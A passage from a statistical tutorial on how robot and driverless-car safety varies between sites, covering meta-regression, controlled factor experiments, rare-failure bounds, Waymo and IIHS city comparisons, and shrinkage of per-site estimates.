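The simplest analysis measures how much of the variation between sites is explained by building type. In the invented data, the robot fails in 2.5% of episodes in labs, 4.2% in offices and 10.0% in homes. The total Q of 47.1 splits into a part within types and a part between types. To get the part within types, the analyst calculates Q separately for each type, using that type's own average, and adds up the results.

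| Part of Q | Value | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within labs | 0.4 | 2 |
| Within offices | 0.6 | 2 |
| Within homes | 9.0 | 3 |
| All within types | 9.9 | 7 |
| Between types | 37.2 | 2 |

Nearly four-fifths of Q lies between building types. The 9.9 within types is not much above the 7 expected by chance, and the excess corresponds to a residual τ² of about 0.04, compared with 0.40 before the sites were grouped by type. Building type therefore seems to account for about 90% of the between-site variance.

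The same analysis can be written as a regression, which meta-analysts call meta-regression when the units are studies or sites:

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = α + β₁Officeᵢ + β₂Homeᵢ + uᵢ.

Officeᵢ is 1 for an office and 0 for any other site, Homeᵢ does the same for homes, and labs are the baseline. The term uᵢ now covers only what the type of building doesn't explain. The odds of failure in a home are an estimated 4.3 times those in a lab (95% interval 2.3 to 8.2). For offices the ratio is 1.7 (0.8 to 3.5), so we can't conclude from these data that offices are worse than labs.

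The 90% is less certain than it looks, because the 95% Q-profile interval for the residual τ² runs from 0 to about 0.32. The homes also still differ from one another, since chance alone would produce a Q of at least 9.0 on 3 degrees of freedom only about 3% of the time.

This matters for prediction because the regression uses one residual variance for every type of site. *Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis* describes the usual medical version, which has the same shared variance. With a shared variance, the prediction interval for a new home is about 6% to 17%, compared with 1.9% to 38% from the four homes alone. Much of that added precision comes from labs and offices, which hardly vary. If homes vary more than labs, and the Q for homes is some evidence that they do, the 6% to 17% interval is too narrow. A manufacturer would be tempted to quote it anyway.

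### Reasons to distrust the split

Ten sites can support very few explanatory variables. Cochrane repeats the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic, and warns that even ten is too few when the characteristic is unevenly distributed across them. Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021), in *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, used a laxer threshold, rating an analysis as at high risk of overfitting if it had fewer than five studies per variable. By either standard, the two variables for offices and homes leave no room for more. An evaluator who adds lighting, floor type and number of residents will get a model that fits these ten buildings very closely but is no help in predicting safety at another.

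The strength of the evidence also depends on when the evaluators chose the types. In the invented data, the three labs have the three lowest failure rates, the offices have the next three, and the homes have the four highest. If building type had nothing to do with failure, the chance of that order would be 1 in 4,200, which is strong evidence if the protocol named the types in advance. But anyone can sort ten sites by their results, cut the list into three, and then look for a feature that sets the groups apart, such as carpet. Someone who tests 20 independent and irrelevant features, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant.

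Even when site types are chosen in advance, a difference between them doesn't show what caused it. Homes have more clutter than labs, more people, more varied light and operators with less training, and the regression combines the effects of all these into a single "home" effect. Cochrane gives the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, which might seem to work better with younger sibling donors. The patient's own age is probably what matters, and siblings tend to be close in age. The company could make the same mistake if it bought brighter lamps because homes were dim, when something else caused the failures. Including a few sites that break the pattern, such as a tidy home and a cluttered lab, would help more than any statistical adjustment afterwards.

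Finally, a pattern across sites may not hold within each site. Suppose people are in the room for 20% of episodes in one home, and the robot fails in 16% of those episodes and 8% of the others. In a second, tidier home, people are there for 80% of episodes, and the robot fails in 8% of those and 4% of the others. The failure rate doubles when people are present in both homes. Yet the overall rate is 9.6% in the first home and 7.2% in the second, so someone who ran a regression on the two averages could conclude that people make the robot safer.

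Meta-analysts call this aggregation bias or the ecological fallacy. Geissbühler and colleagues found that 53 of 81 published meta-regressions (65%) were susceptible to it. Of the 81, 57 had at least one of the three faults they looked for, and only two of these discussed the limitations frankly.

Robot evaluators can avoid the problem more easily than medical reviewers, who often have only the published averages. They can record for every episode whether anyone was in the room, how bright it was and which object the robot handled, then compare episodes within each site. Conditions usually vary a lot within a site. Atreya and colleagues note that RoboArena evaluators often changed the lighting, camera viewpoint, tablecloth and objects even when the robot stayed in one place.

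### Changing one factor at a time

The dim episodes in the records may still have been the evening ones, when the family was at home. An experiment can rule this out because the experimenter decides which episodes are dim. *HolidayFactory 1.0* states that, to isolate one factor in a simulated factory, the evaluator needs matched versions of a scene that differ only in that factor.

Huang and colleagues did this with a real arm in VLA-REPLICA, the tabletop kit that gave similar results at a second location. They tested two policies on three tasks, first with the standard setup, then with the light inside the box switched off, and then with the wrist camera moved 2 centimetres to the left. Each figure is a success rate over 15 attempts. ACT never succeeded at the other two tasks, even with the standard setup.

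| Policy and task | Standard setup | Box light off | Wrist camera moved 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, folding a towel | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| π0.5, folding a towel | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| π0.5, putting blocks in a box | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| π0.5, pressing a button a set number of times | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Some of the smaller drops could be chance, but ACT's fall from 0.60 to 0.07 and π0.5's from 1.00 to 0.40 are too large for that. On the towel task, the light affected ACT more and the camera affected π0.5 more. So the two policies could rank differently in a dim home than in one with a badly mounted camera, which is the kind of site-by-policy interaction described earlier. The team also added random errors of about 5 degrees to the arm's calibration. In the attempts they watched, π0.5 then missed the objects and completed none of the tasks, but they didn't formally count the results.

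Because these rates measure success rather than safety, they only suggest that light and camera position are worth including in a safety test.

A result for one factor also doesn't necessarily carry over to other policies. *RoboLab* ran similar tests in simulation on two simple tasks. Its version of π0.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts with the wrist camera displaced, 85% with the external camera displaced, and 90–100% under changes of lighting, including very dim and overexposed scenes. These results match VLA-REPLICA's for the wrist camera but not for lighting. One plausible reason is that the VLA-REPLICA policies learned their tasks from 500 demonstrations recorded in a single light box, while RoboLab's had learned from a large collection of recordings made in many places. The tasks and robots also differed, and simulated light may be easier to handle than real light.

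Testing one factor at a time can miss combined effects, such as when a moved camera matters only in poor light. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a fuller design, in which a real robot arm attempted three tabletop tasks under every combination of settings for three factors, while the lighting and the arm's starting position stayed constant. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and seven factors with two settings each make 128.

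In the ten-site study, the evaluators could sensibly start by testing one suspected cause in one home. If they suspect the light in Home 2, they can bring in a bright lamp and toss a coin before each episode to decide whether to switch it on. Random order prevents a gradual change, such as a camera working loose, from looking like an effect of the lamp. If the lamp halved the failure rate from 15% to 7.5%, they would need about 275 episodes in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a home with a 6% failure rate, they would need about 750 in each condition to detect a halving. Because safety failures are so rare, it makes sense to screen many factors for their effect on task success, then test only one or two for their effect on safety.

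A large effect in an experiment doesn't mean that the factor explains much of the variation between sites. If a condition adds β to the log-odds of failure and occurs at a share q of sites, independently of everything else, it contributes

β² × q(1 − q)

to τ². Dim light that doubles the odds (β = 0.7) at 30% of sites contributes 0.10, a quarter of the 0.40 in the invented data. A displaced camera that multiplies the odds by seven (β = 2) but occurs at 2% of sites contributes 0.08. The experiment supplies β, but only a survey of ordinary buildings can supply q.

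### Swapping robots and operators

A lamp is easy to switch on and off, but nobody can switch off a robot's manufacturing quirks or an operator's temperament. Evaluators can, however, move robots and operators between sites. In a crossed design, several robots each work at several sites, and the log-odds of failure for robot j at site i with operator k become

μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + oₖ,

where the last three terms are the effects of the site, the robot and the operator. Each has its own variance, called a variance component. In a study where every site has its own robot and operator, τ² is the sum of the three components and nothing in the data can divide it.

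Home 1 had 12 failures in 200 episodes with its own robot, A, and Home 2 had 30 in 200 with its robot, B. Suppose the evaluators swap the robots, keep the same operator throughout, and run another 200 episodes in each home.

| | Home 1 | Home 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 12 failures (6%) | 24 failures (12%) |
| Robot B | 16 failures (8%) | 30 failures (15%) |

The original gap between the homes was 1.02 on the log-odds scale. With the same robot in both homes, the gap averages 0.73, and with both robots in the same home, robot B is worse by an average of 0.28. So the home accounts for a little over 70% of the original gap and the robot for the rest. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.25, so the effect of the home is probably real, but the robot might have no effect.

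Moving a robot also means reinstalling it, so the swap mixes the effects of the robot's hardware with those of its installation. Taking a robot down and reinstalling it in the same home would separate the two. This is worth doing at a few sites, since one policy's T-shirt folding collapsed completely after a laboratory was reorganised.

Adding operators needn't multiply the work. With three of each, nine visits are enough if every operator meets each home and each robot once:

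| | Home 1 | Home 2 | Home 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
| Robot B | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 1 |
| Robot C | Operator 3 | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |

This arrangement, a Latin square, works only if the effects of robot, home and operator add together without interacting. If robot B's weak camera matters only in Home 3, which is dark, the analysis may attribute the resulting failures to operator 1, who ran robot B there. Three robots are also too few to show much about robots in general. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three units runs from about half the estimate to six times it, and noise in the failure counts adds further uncertainty.

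The components are still useful for deciding what to fix. Suppose a larger crossed study divided the τ² of 0.40 into 0.28 for the site, 0.08 for the robot and 0.04 for the operator. Making all the robots identical would then reduce τ² to 0.32. The range of failure rates that covers 95% of sites would shrink only from 1.6–16% to about 1.8–15%, so a company with these results should spend its money on improving how the robot copes with different houses.

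Hardly any robot study has tested every robot at every site. In the shelf-unit study by Gläßer and colleagues, for example, each robot stayed in its own laboratory. The closest attempt may be *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (2020), in which Tani, Daniele and colleagues used toy-sized cars that follow a lane through a model town. They first ran one car nine times in one laboratory, then three cars three times each in the same laboratory, and finally one car in Zurich and a different one in Chicago, six times each. The standard deviation of the car's position in its lane was 1.3 cm for the single car, 3.4 cm for the three cars and 2.5 cm for the two laboratories.

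The two laboratories used different cars, yet the spread between them was smaller than the spread among three cars in one room. This suggests that the car mattered more than the laboratory. The evidence is weak because it comes from three cars and two deliberately standardised sites. Tani and colleagues also calculated the spread along the route, so their figures don't convert into variance components. To separate the effect of the car from that of the laboratory, they would have had to ship the cars across the Atlantic and run them again in the other laboratory.

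### What simulation can map

Simulation makes it easy to vary many factors at once. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) mapped the failures of a simulated arm that picks up an object and puts it down. A scripted controller, which follows a written program instead of a learned policy, made 10,000 attempts with random values of eight properties, including the object's friction and mass, errors in the robot's joint positions, and the number of obstacles. Kim then ran 10,000 more attempts in the region where the arm succeeded 30–70% of the time, because conditions where it always succeeds or always fails provide little information about where success changes to failure.

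A logistic regression on these results gives a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

(1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula. A fuller risk model assigns a higher risk to a failed attempt than to a successful one 78% of the time. Friction was the strongest predictor, followed by mass and joint error.

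The map also shows that success can be a poor stand-in for safety. With slippery objects, the arm most commonly failed by running out of time. With the grippiest objects, it failed less often, but collisions became the most common kind of failure, at 43%. Improving the grip would raise the success rate but might improve safety much less.

No one has yet confirmed the formula on a real robot. Kim expects the ranking of factors to carry over better than the exact thresholds, and plans 500 attempts with a real arm to test this. The map also leaves out light and camera position, because it describes a scripted controller rather than a policy that acts on images.

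Kim reports that a version of the policy GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in the simulator it was trained for, and in none of 68 scenarios in another. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the objects, tables and camera placement also changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A plain multi-site study has much the same problem. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were possible, though this probably does not test the camera images or the conversion of the policy's outputs into movements. Whatever the cause, the score in the first simulator did not predict the score in the second, and a real kitchen is likely to differ from both.

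Simulators can do better at ranking policies. RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena's real-world tests did. A random ordering would match one time in 24.

Simulation may be most useful for making up for the shortage of sites. Ten sites are too few to estimate separate effects for friction, mass, clutter and light, but evaluators can use a simulator to fix the weight of each factor in advance and combine them into a single risk score. They then measure the conditions at each site, calculate its score before running any episodes, and use the score as the only explanatory variable in the regression. Because the weights are already fixed, nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. If the score reduces τ² much below 0.40, the simulated factors probably matter in real buildings too.

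Some data would still have to come from the sites themselves. One example is the overall failure rate, because a simulator can rank ten kitchens correctly and still get the rate wrong for every one. Others are how often each condition occurs, what residents do while the robot is moving, and how much robots of the same model differ, which Kim leaves for future work.

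## Rare failures: driverless cars in four cities

Most of the 120 safety failures in the invented data may have been minor. Suppose the evaluators count only serious failures, in which the robot injures somebody, and find none in 2,000 episodes at ten sites. The observed rate is then 0% at every site, but the true rates could still be above zero and differ between sites.

If a site's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, for each site and 3/2,000, or 0.15%, for all ten sites together.

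The 0.15% bound applies only to the average rate across the ten tested sites. Suppose nine of them had a true rate of zero and the tenth had a rate of 1.5%. The average would be 0.15%, and the chance of a clean result would still be about 5%, but people in the tenth building would face a rate ten times the pooled bound.

Untested buildings could be worse still. A robot might injure someone in 0.5% of episodes, averaged over all buildings. If the rate were 0.5% in every building, only about one in 23,000 studies of 2,000 episodes would find no injuries. If the rate were 5% in one building in ten and zero in the rest, 35% of studies that chose ten buildings at random would find no injuries, because the sample would often miss the dangerous buildings.

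### Failures per mile and per hour

Analysts count driverless cars' crashes per million miles because the cars don't work in episodes. They usually model the number of crashes at site i as a Poisson variable with mean λᵢEᵢ, where Eᵢ is the exposure in millions of miles and λᵢ is the crash rate per million miles. If a site has no crashes, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/Eᵢ on λᵢ.

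Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage and crash rates for each city. Through June 2026, it had no crashes involving a serious or fatal injury in three of those cities.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
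| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles the evidence for a large reduction is strong. In Atlanta the upper bound is above the human benchmark, and a fleet that crashed exactly as often as people do would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time. An earlier Waymo post cited Atlanta's first 5.4 million miles, with no serious crashes against about 1.2 expected. At the human rate, that would happen about 30% of the time. (The same post reports statistically significant reductions in Atlanta for injury and airbag crashes, which are much more common.)

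A robot's operating hours are the natural equivalent of a car's miles. To show that its robots seriously injure someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs 30,000 hours without such an injury. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would reach that total in just over five weeks. No test team could run that many hours in supervised episodes, so the evidence has to come from ordinary use.

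### Why zeros can't supply τ²

If no site has a failure, the data contain no information about the between-site variance. In the binomial model with random site effects, any τ, however large, fits equally well if μ is low enough, because nearly every site then has a true rate close to zero and the model predicts no failures at any of the ten sites with near certainty. Calculating Q with a continuity correction doesn't help, because the normal approximations behind it break down at very low event rates, as *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) warns for medical trials.

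Waymo's published rates imply about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. That is too few to estimate how much the rate of serious crashes varies between cities.

One remedy is to take τ from other data. Suppose the ten sites had no serious failures, and serious failures vary between buildings as much as ordinary ones do in the invented data (τ = 0.63). At the 95% limit, the median site's rate is then about 0.13%, and 95% of sites have rates below about 0.4%. This upper bound rises to about 0.7% if τ is 1.2, the top of the earlier interval, and falls to the pooled 0.15% if τ is zero. The choice of τ thus changes the bound almost fivefold.

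The evaluators can give τ a prior instead of fixing it, as in the earlier Bayesian model. In *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) combined a binomial model with a weak prior for the treatment effect. In their simulations, this reduced bias and shortened the intervals, with similar coverage.

But a prior can't replace data from missing sites. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, modelled 648 Waymo crashes in four cities to help insurers set prices in new ones. With a half-normal prior of standard deviation 1 for the spread between cities, predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude. Even after Jang halved the standard deviation, the 95% interval for Miami ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles.

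The medians of those predictions are doubtful too. For Miami, Boston and Denver they were between 0.7 and 1.2, all below the lowest rate in the four tested cities, which was 2.9. Apparently the predictions leave out the effect of the software version involved in most of the crashes.

### Counting less serious events

Evaluators can also count precursors, which are less serious events that happen more often and are assumed to have the same causes as serious ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the company tracked low-severity collisions because 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large changes in them.

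The method depends on how precursors turn into harm. If a share rᵢ of precursors at site i become serious failures, the serious failure rate is sᵢ = pᵢrᵢ, and

ln sᵢ = ln pᵢ + ln rᵢ.

If rᵢ is the same everywhere, serious failure rates vary between sites as much as precursor rates do, and the evaluators can use the precursors' τ. If rᵢ varies independently of pᵢ, the variance of ln rᵢ adds to τ². In the invented data, a standard deviation of 0.5 for ln rᵢ would raise τ² from 0.40 to 0.65. If precursors tend to be less harmful at sites that have more of them, serious failure rates could vary less than precursor rates.

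*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. In both states, stretches with more hard braking had more crashes. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If that logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate is associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. If rᵢ were constant, the increase would be 100% in both states.

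Part of this shortfall is probably noise. The braking data cover one month and the crashes about ten years, and errors in a predictor pull its coefficient towards zero. But noise alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between two states. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near misses are reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for measuring absolute risk.

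The same problem appears in the cities where Waymo operates. The table lists Jang's rates for all crashes reported to the federal government from June 2025 to April 2026, alongside Waymo's injury rates for its whole driverless history.

| City | All reported crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per 100 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.56 | 19 |
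| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.86 | 12 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.52 | 5 |

Austin has the highest crash rate and the lowest injury rate. But its crash rate is almost certainly too high, because Jang estimated each city's miles from its share of earlier driving. That method gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, while Waymo's totals imply over 10 million in the first half of 2026 alone. Doubling Austin's miles would bring its crash rate close to those of San Francisco and Los Angeles. Phoenix would still stand out, with less than half of San Francisco's crash rate and nearly the same injury rate.

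The two columns also cover different periods, so this is only a rough test. But an evaluator who compared injury risk in these cities using all reported crashes would have been badly wrong about at least one of them. For a robot, lightly touching someone's arm is probably a better precursor of injury than knocking a cup, because it involves contact with a person.

### Four cities against human drivers

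The best-documented comparison of one automated system across several places comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report nearly any contact, but people often don't report even sizeable crashes. The researchers therefore read the account of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

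The researchers cut 1,692 records to 736 distinct crashes on public roads, involving several companies, and judged 22% of these to be possibly police-reportable. Waymo cars without a driver accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles. The crash rates for human drivers came from state police records and federal mileage estimates for each urban area. Both the Waymo and human data excluded freeways. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

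Teoh and colleagues give no intervals for individual cities, but their counts are enough to calculate them. The ratio in the table is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
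| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.13–3.7) |

These are reductions of 76%, 35% and 71%, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The overall 68% reduction is close to a pooled rate, and seven-eighths of the miles it is based on come from Phoenix and San Francisco.

The earlier method for Q and τ² works here with the logarithms of the rate ratios, which are −1.44, −0.43, −1.24 and 0.04. The human crash counts are so large that each logarithm's variance is almost exactly 1 divided by the number of Waymo crashes in that city. Q is 16.6 on 3 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 1,000 studies. The estimated τ² is 0.35, which makes τ 0.59.

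So the ratios differ between cities, but four cities are too few to estimate precisely by how much. The Q-profile interval for τ runs from 0.19 to 2.5. A city one standard deviation above the median would have a ratio 1.2 times the median at the low end of that interval and 12 times the median at the high end.

The random-effects average is a ratio of 0.42, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.83. The prediction interval for a fifth city runs from 0.02 to 8, so the cars could have 98% fewer crashes than human drivers there or eight times as many. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the interval is 0.05 to 3.7, which is hardly more useful. Nobody who has followed these cars would take an eightfold increase seriously, but that confidence has to come from other knowledge, such as how the company tests before it opens in a city, because four ratios can't justify it.

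### What the differences between cities mean

Austin contributes little to this result. Over 555,000 miles, human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes, and Waymo had two, which was reported as 4% more. One crash would have been 48% fewer, and three would have been 55% more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the sample was relatively small.

Most of Q comes from the contrast between San Francisco and Phoenix. Without San Francisco, Q falls to 4.1 on 2 degrees of freedom, which chance could easily produce. Chance could also explain the differences between Waymo's own crash rates in the four cities (Q is 3.8 on 3 degrees of freedom). But the human crash rates vary far more than chance allows, because San Francisco's is about half of Phoenix's and each rate is based on tens or hundreds of thousands of crashes.

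That low human rate may reflect the area it covers more than how people there drive. Waymo drove mostly within the city of San Francisco, but the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. If the human rate on Waymo's streets were twice the rate for the whole area, San Francisco's ratio would fall to 0.33 and τ² would fall from 0.35 to 0.05. Nearly all of the apparent variation between cities would disappear, even though the cars had driven no differently.

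Reporting rules differ as well. Arizona police reports cover crashes with at least $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which could make human drivers in Phoenix look worse. The human crash rate in Phoenix also rose from 4.56 in 2023 to 5.55 in 2024, even though the number of crashes barely changed, because recorded mileage fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion. Teoh's team suspects a data error or a change in reporting.

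The Waymo counts depend on judgement too. The team classed 39 of the 64 crashes as only "maybe" reportable and included them to be cautious. Without them, the overall reduction would be 88%. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar rule to the federal reports. The model classified 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If coders are stricter about a kind of crash that is common in one city, that city's ratio will change.

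The cars changed over the same period. Waymo's rate fell from 2.44 in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024 in San Francisco, and from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix. These drops are based on 6 to 20 crashes a year, so they could be chance, but new software and a larger service area could also have caused them. Phoenix's average includes driving from 2021, while Austin's includes driving only from 2024, so the difference between them partly reflects different software versions and different kinds of street.

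### Waymo's figures by city

Waymo's figures cover five times as many miles as the IIHS study and focus on crashes with any reported injury. The company takes police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, Waymo's figures | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
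|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | – |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in one column and the smallest of the three big cities in the other, partly because one column counts injuries and the other counts all police-reportable crashes. In the IIHS data, injury crashes alone were 82% lower in Phoenix, 76% lower in San Francisco and 78% lower in Los Angeles, but these figures are based on only 14 crashes in total.

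The baselines explain much of the rest. Waymo's human benchmark is about 1.4 times IIHS's human injury rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, roughly what correcting for unreported crashes would produce. In San Francisco it is 5.2 times IIHS's rate (6.71 against 1.28). Waymo's method fits the actual streets better, so its figure is probably closer to the risk a human driver would face there. But comparisons between cities are unreliable when two careful teams can produce baselines that differ fivefold.

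Multiplying rates by miles gives about 52, 55, 58, 11 and 7 injury crashes in the five cities. With these counts, τ² for the log rate ratios is 0.37, almost the same as in the IIHS data. The prediction interval for a sixth city runs from 98% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 61% more.

Waymo's own injury rates, with no human comparison, vary much less between cities. Their Q is 6.2 on 4 degrees of freedom, τ is about 0.13, and the prediction interval for a new city is 0.4 to 1.1 injury crashes per million miles. We can therefore predict Waymo's injury crash rate in a new city much better than we can predict how it will compare with the rate for human drivers there. This conclusion is tentative because, with five cities, the true τ could be as high as 0.6.

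Atlanta provides a small check on how well data from some cities predict the rate in another. Data from the other four cities alone would have predicted a rate between 0.3 and 1.5, and Atlanta's is 0.81. The predicted ratio to human drivers would have been between 0.01 and 4, a range so wide that almost no result could contradict it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened to the public in ten American cities by early 2026, so stronger checks should soon be possible.

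All these figures change over time. An earlier edition of Waymo's page gave San Francisco 0.88 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 7.91, and both have since fallen by 15% or more. The benchmarks still don't adjust for time of day, which could matter a good deal, because the human mileage data are annual averages. In an analysis that did adjust for it, Waymo (2026) estimated that 53% of the crashes its cars avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, according to release notes from Waymo (2025), so counts of minor crashes from before and after that date aren't comparable.

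### What carries over to robots indoors

Most robotics companies will probably have worse data than this. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. The 41 possibly reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a rival service, therefore can't be turned into a rate. A robot maker that logs incidents but not hours of operation in each building will have the same problem. Those hours have to include only the time a robot spends moving, since a robot that spends most of the day on its charger would otherwise look very safe.

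Robots usually have no human baseline either. Nobody records how often people break glasses or bump into children while tidying a kitchen. A company can instead compare the robot's failures per hour with a limit it chose beforehand, which avoids the baseline that caused most of the trouble in the driverless-car comparison. This can't show whether the robot is safer than a person doing the same chores. To find that out, the company would have to pay people to do the chores in a sample of the same homes and score them the same way as the robot. It could afford to measure knocked cups this way, but not injuries.

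Routine procedures can also distort a count of serious events. In Jang's study of crash types, only the driverless car needed towing in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle did in 159, even though driverless cars are more often the stationary vehicle that gets hit. Fleet operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, so towing is a poor sign of damage. A count of service visits to robots would be misleading in the same way if some sites called a technician after every stop.

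About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, and Jang attributes 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes to this. Similarly, a home robot that works while the family is out will injure fewer people than an identical one that works at dinner time. Evaluators should therefore calculate injuries per hour of operation with people within reach, so that a home doesn't look safe only because its owners are rarely there.

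A company that has incident reports but no record of operating hours can still compare the mix of failures, as Jang did for all the companies that file crash reports. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was about a fifth to a half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. A robot company might similarly find that contact with people accounts for 5% of failures in offices and 30% in homes. That would be a good reason to look at how the robot moves around people at home. It would not show that homes are more dangerous, because the same percentages would appear if homes had fewer failures of every other kind.

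## Judging single sites and deciding where to deploy

The prediction interval is for untested buildings. Someone also has to judge the ten tested sites, for example by deciding whether to leave the robot running in Home 2, where it failed in 15.0% of episodes, and whether Lab 1 is as safe as its 2.0% failure rate suggests. Each site's own 200 episodes are the most direct evidence about it, but they give a noisy estimate of its failure rate. The other nine sites help because they show which failure rates are common.

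### Shrinkage

Shrinkage combines the two kinds of evidence. It pulls each site's estimate towards the average of all the sites, and pulls harder when the site has less data. On the log-odds scale, the shrunken estimate is

m + B(x − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + v).

A site's adjusted log-odds are a weighted average of its observed log-odds, x, and the random-effects average, m. B is the weight on x, and v is the noise variance of x. Home 2 has a v of 0.039, so with τ² = 0.40 its B is 0.91. Its log-odds move from −1.73 to −1.84, which corresponds to a failure rate of 13.8%. Lab 1 had only four failures, so its v is 0.255 and its B is 0.61. Its failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.9%.

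| Site | Observed rate | Weight on own data (B) | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 2.0% | 0.61 | 2.9% |
| Lab 2 | 3.0% | 0.70 | 3.6% |
| Lab 3 | 2.5% | 0.66 | 3.2% |
| Office 1 | 4.0% | 0.75 | 4.3% |
| Office 2 | 5.0% | 0.79 | 5.1% |
| Office 3 | 3.5% | 0.73 | 3.9% |
| Home 1 | 6.0% | 0.82 | 5.9% |
| Home 2 | 15.0% | 0.91 | 13.8% |
| Home 3 | 9.0% | 0.87 | 8.4% |
| Home 4 | 10.0% | 0.88 | 9.3% |

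The site with the highest observed rate is usually safer than that rate suggests, and the site with the lowest is usually more dangerous, because a site's rank depends on luck as well as its true risk. If all ten sites had a true rate of 6%, the highest observed rate would average nearly 9%, and the lowest about 3.5%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a form of shrinkage that adapts to the size of each observed effect, which gives some protection if the assumed distribution is wrong.

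Shrinkage can change which site looks safest when sites have different amounts of data. *Rgbp* (2016), which describes software for these models, compares two hospitals, one with a death rate of 1.50% among 602 patients and the other with a rate of 2.01% among 1,340. After shrinkage, the second hospital seemed the better choice.

Shrinkage can't produce a reliable ranking from too little data. *Empirical Bayes methods for monitoring health care quality* (2020) analysed 112 birth centres. For caesarean sections, an average of 695 patients per centre was enough to distinguish the centres' rates well. For deaths among very premature babies, with an average of 14 patients per centre, shrinkage made the differences more realistic but did little to improve the ranking. In the invented data, the chance that Home 4 is really more dangerous than Home 3 is only about 63%.

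### What shrinkage can hide

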